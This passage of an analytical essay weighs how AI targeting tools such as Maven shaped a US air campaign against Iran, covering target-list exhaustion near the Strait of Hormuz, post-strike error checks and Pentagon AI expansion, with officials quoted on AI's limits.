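On 26 November, O'Connor compared the promise of the first day with the state of the war nine months later. Iran was still striking American forces and tankers, the strait was "effectively blockaded", and even Trump and Vice President Vance had acknowledged that the war probably contributed to their party's losses in the midterm elections. The article is milder than its headline, in which AI "betrayed" the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had mostly done what their developers programmed them to do.

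Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, said the military uses these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. The software does not assess whether hitting more targets sooner leads to victory, and in his view leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He thinks the focus on the number of targets American forces struck came at the expense of the strategy the strikes were supposed to serve.

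Hegseth's briefings give Feldstein some support. On 13 March, Hegseth presented the number of strikes as an achievement in itself, and his department's AI chief later used a count of targets to show Congress what Maven could do. These counts are available every morning, while an estimate of how many missiles Iran can still build takes months and may be wrong.

But leaders made this mistake long before AI. O'Connor mentions Korea, Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had overwhelming firepower and still struggled to get a decisive result. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, published in August, Arquilla (2026) described Iran as another failure of strategic air power, "even AI-aided". If he is right, the campaign would probably have disappointed however fast the targeting was, and AI at most encouraged leaders to expect more.

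Arquilla blames an obsession with tempo for the strikes on schools and hospitals. He calculates that at about 500 targets a day, each one got less than three minutes of analysis. But that figure assumes the military examined one target at a time, so it doesn't measure how long anyone looked at each target.

There is also no slower American campaign against Iran to compare with this one. A slower campaign might have avoided some mistakes, but it might also have given Iran more time to move its launchers and fire at Gulf cities. Feldstein's argument that the strikes were not enough to win could still hold even if speed made every strike more effective.

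### The exhausted target list

O'Connor writes that in July Cooper told Washington that the list of designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". The original Axios story, which Ya Libnan reproduces in *U.S. CENTCOM commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026), made a narrower claim and relied on two unnamed sources. CENTCOM declined to comment.

According to those sources, Cooper was talking about two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz. On 16 July, *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate* (McIntyre, 2026) had described the heaviest bombing since the start of the war. About a week later, Cooper advised stopping. He said the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships, most of the campaign's targets were gone, and there was no point in continuing at the same level. Trump paused the bombing on 24 July. Cooper's advice was one reason,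 and talks between Oman and Iran may have been another. General Caine had also warned that American forces were short of interceptors, the missiles that shoot down incoming missiles and drones.

Many targets remained elsewhere in Iran. Cooper said a possible next step was for the military to return to major combat and strike the remaining 20 percent of the targets it had designated for Operation Epic Fury. If the 13,000 targets it had struck were the other 80 percent, about 3,250 remained. If the roughly 4,000 of those that emerged during the fighting were never on the list, about 2,250 remained. At the spring's average pace, striking the remaining targets would take a week to ten days.

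So the US was short of targets that served a particular purpose, which in July was to stop attacks on ships. Maven mainly makes target lists longer, but it can add only things that exist and that some sensor can detect.

Suppose Iran has 100 boats and launch sites near the strait, and sensors can detect 60 of them. A slow process might take a month to destroy those 60, and a fast one a week. Either way, 40 remain, and finding them would take better sensors or intelligence. If Iran then brings in five new boats a week, fast targeting becomes useful again, because it can catch each one before it lays many mines. That is a good reason to keep watching the strait, but it doesn't require two weeks of heavy bombing.

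An officer can always make the target list longer by accepting weaker evidence or less important objects. A program will also produce a longer list if someone lowers the confidence it requires or adds a category such as "warehouse". The extra strikes would do less to protect shipping and carry more risk of hitting something civilian, so someone has to recognise when the list no longer serves its purpose. Cooper apparently did so in July, which counts against the claim that American leaders in general confused scale with victory.

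At CENTCOM's headquarters on 10 June, Hegseth told reporters that the command had used the ceasefire to refine its "intelligence and target sets" and that its ability to identify targets would be vastly better than in February, according to Iran International's *US improved intelligence and targeting capabilities on Iran, Hegseth says* (2026). That may have been true, but six weeks later a better target list had helped to damage Iran's forces around the strait and had not reopened it to normal traffic.

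The pause did not last. In Fox News' *Former CENTCOM deputy says Iran in ‘last gasp’* (2026), Robert Harward, a retired admiral and former deputy head of CENTCOM, said on 1 August that American forces had moved from attacking launch sites to attacking the factories that supply them, and that Iran might be at its "last gasp". This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's claim in April that the factories were already gone, and it conflicts with Lamson, who wrote in October that attacks on the missile and drone industries had stopped in April. Harward may have been describing a plan or a few strikes. Either way, Iran was still making missiles three months after he spoke.

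### Checking the results

Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Naval Analyses' centre on AI and has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody "checks the answer afterwards". He was less interested in whether a person or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. AI that copies the existing process can repeat such errors faster. Without assessing the effects, the military can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

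Minab fits this description, because months after the strike nobody had ordered the standard intelligence review that might have shown other commanders what went wrong. Lewis's argument also applies to the war aims. The military can count burnt-out factories quickly, but it also needed to know how many finished parts were in storage elsewhere. Checking that might have stopped Hegseth from announcing that Iran could no longer build missiles.

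Checking every strike in depth would take a great deal of work, but investigators could estimate the number of errors from a random sample. If they checked 300 of the 13,000 targets and found that six, or 2 percent, were not what the record described, that would suggest about 260 such errors in the whole campaign, with a plausible range of roughly 100 to 560. The range is wide, but the Pentagon could use the estimate as a baseline for later campaigns.

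Comparing AI's target suggestions with those of human analysts would require a larger sample and a record of which of them proposed each target. If the military didn't keep such a record in Iran, it has lost much of what it could have learned about its software.

Checks after a strike can't replace careful review beforehand, because they come too late for anyone killed by mistake. They can show which kinds of records are most often wrong, and reviewers could then spend more time on those. Lewis added that militaries don't get civilian-protection features in AI tools because they seldom ask for them. CENTCOM's changes to Maven after Minab support his point, since within months Palantir was able to add a function that spots inconsistent intelligence.

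### What the Pentagon changed

Most of the Pentagon's best-known steps between June and November expanded the use of AI in targeting. It launched Agent Network in June, and the Marine Corps widened access to Maven in October. CENTCOM announced a joint military AI task force with the United Arab Emirates, the first such task force between the United States and another country. According to The Washington Institute, CENTCOM also used a tool like Maven to help Saudi Arabia develop targets against the Houthis in Yemen.

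The changes after Minab were corrections within that expansion. They improve how the military checks targets, but they don't help a commander judge whether striking those targets will help end the war sooner.

Some officials are more cautious about what AI can do. At an industry forum on 5 November, Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and taken a huge burden off analysts. But he said that developers have continually overpromised automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). In his view, AI can search and query data for an analyst but can't yet replace the analyst's judgement. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, also described AI as supporting people rather than replacing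 them, and gave personnel management and logistics as examples of where it helps.

Damchik's distinction fits the war well, although neither official was talking about Iran and their remarks at a forum do not set Pentagon policy. Recognising a launcher in a picture is the kind of task he thinks AI does well. Working out how many missiles Iran can assemble from stored parts, or whether another week of bombing would persuade shipowners to return to the strait, is the kind of analysis he says people still have to do.
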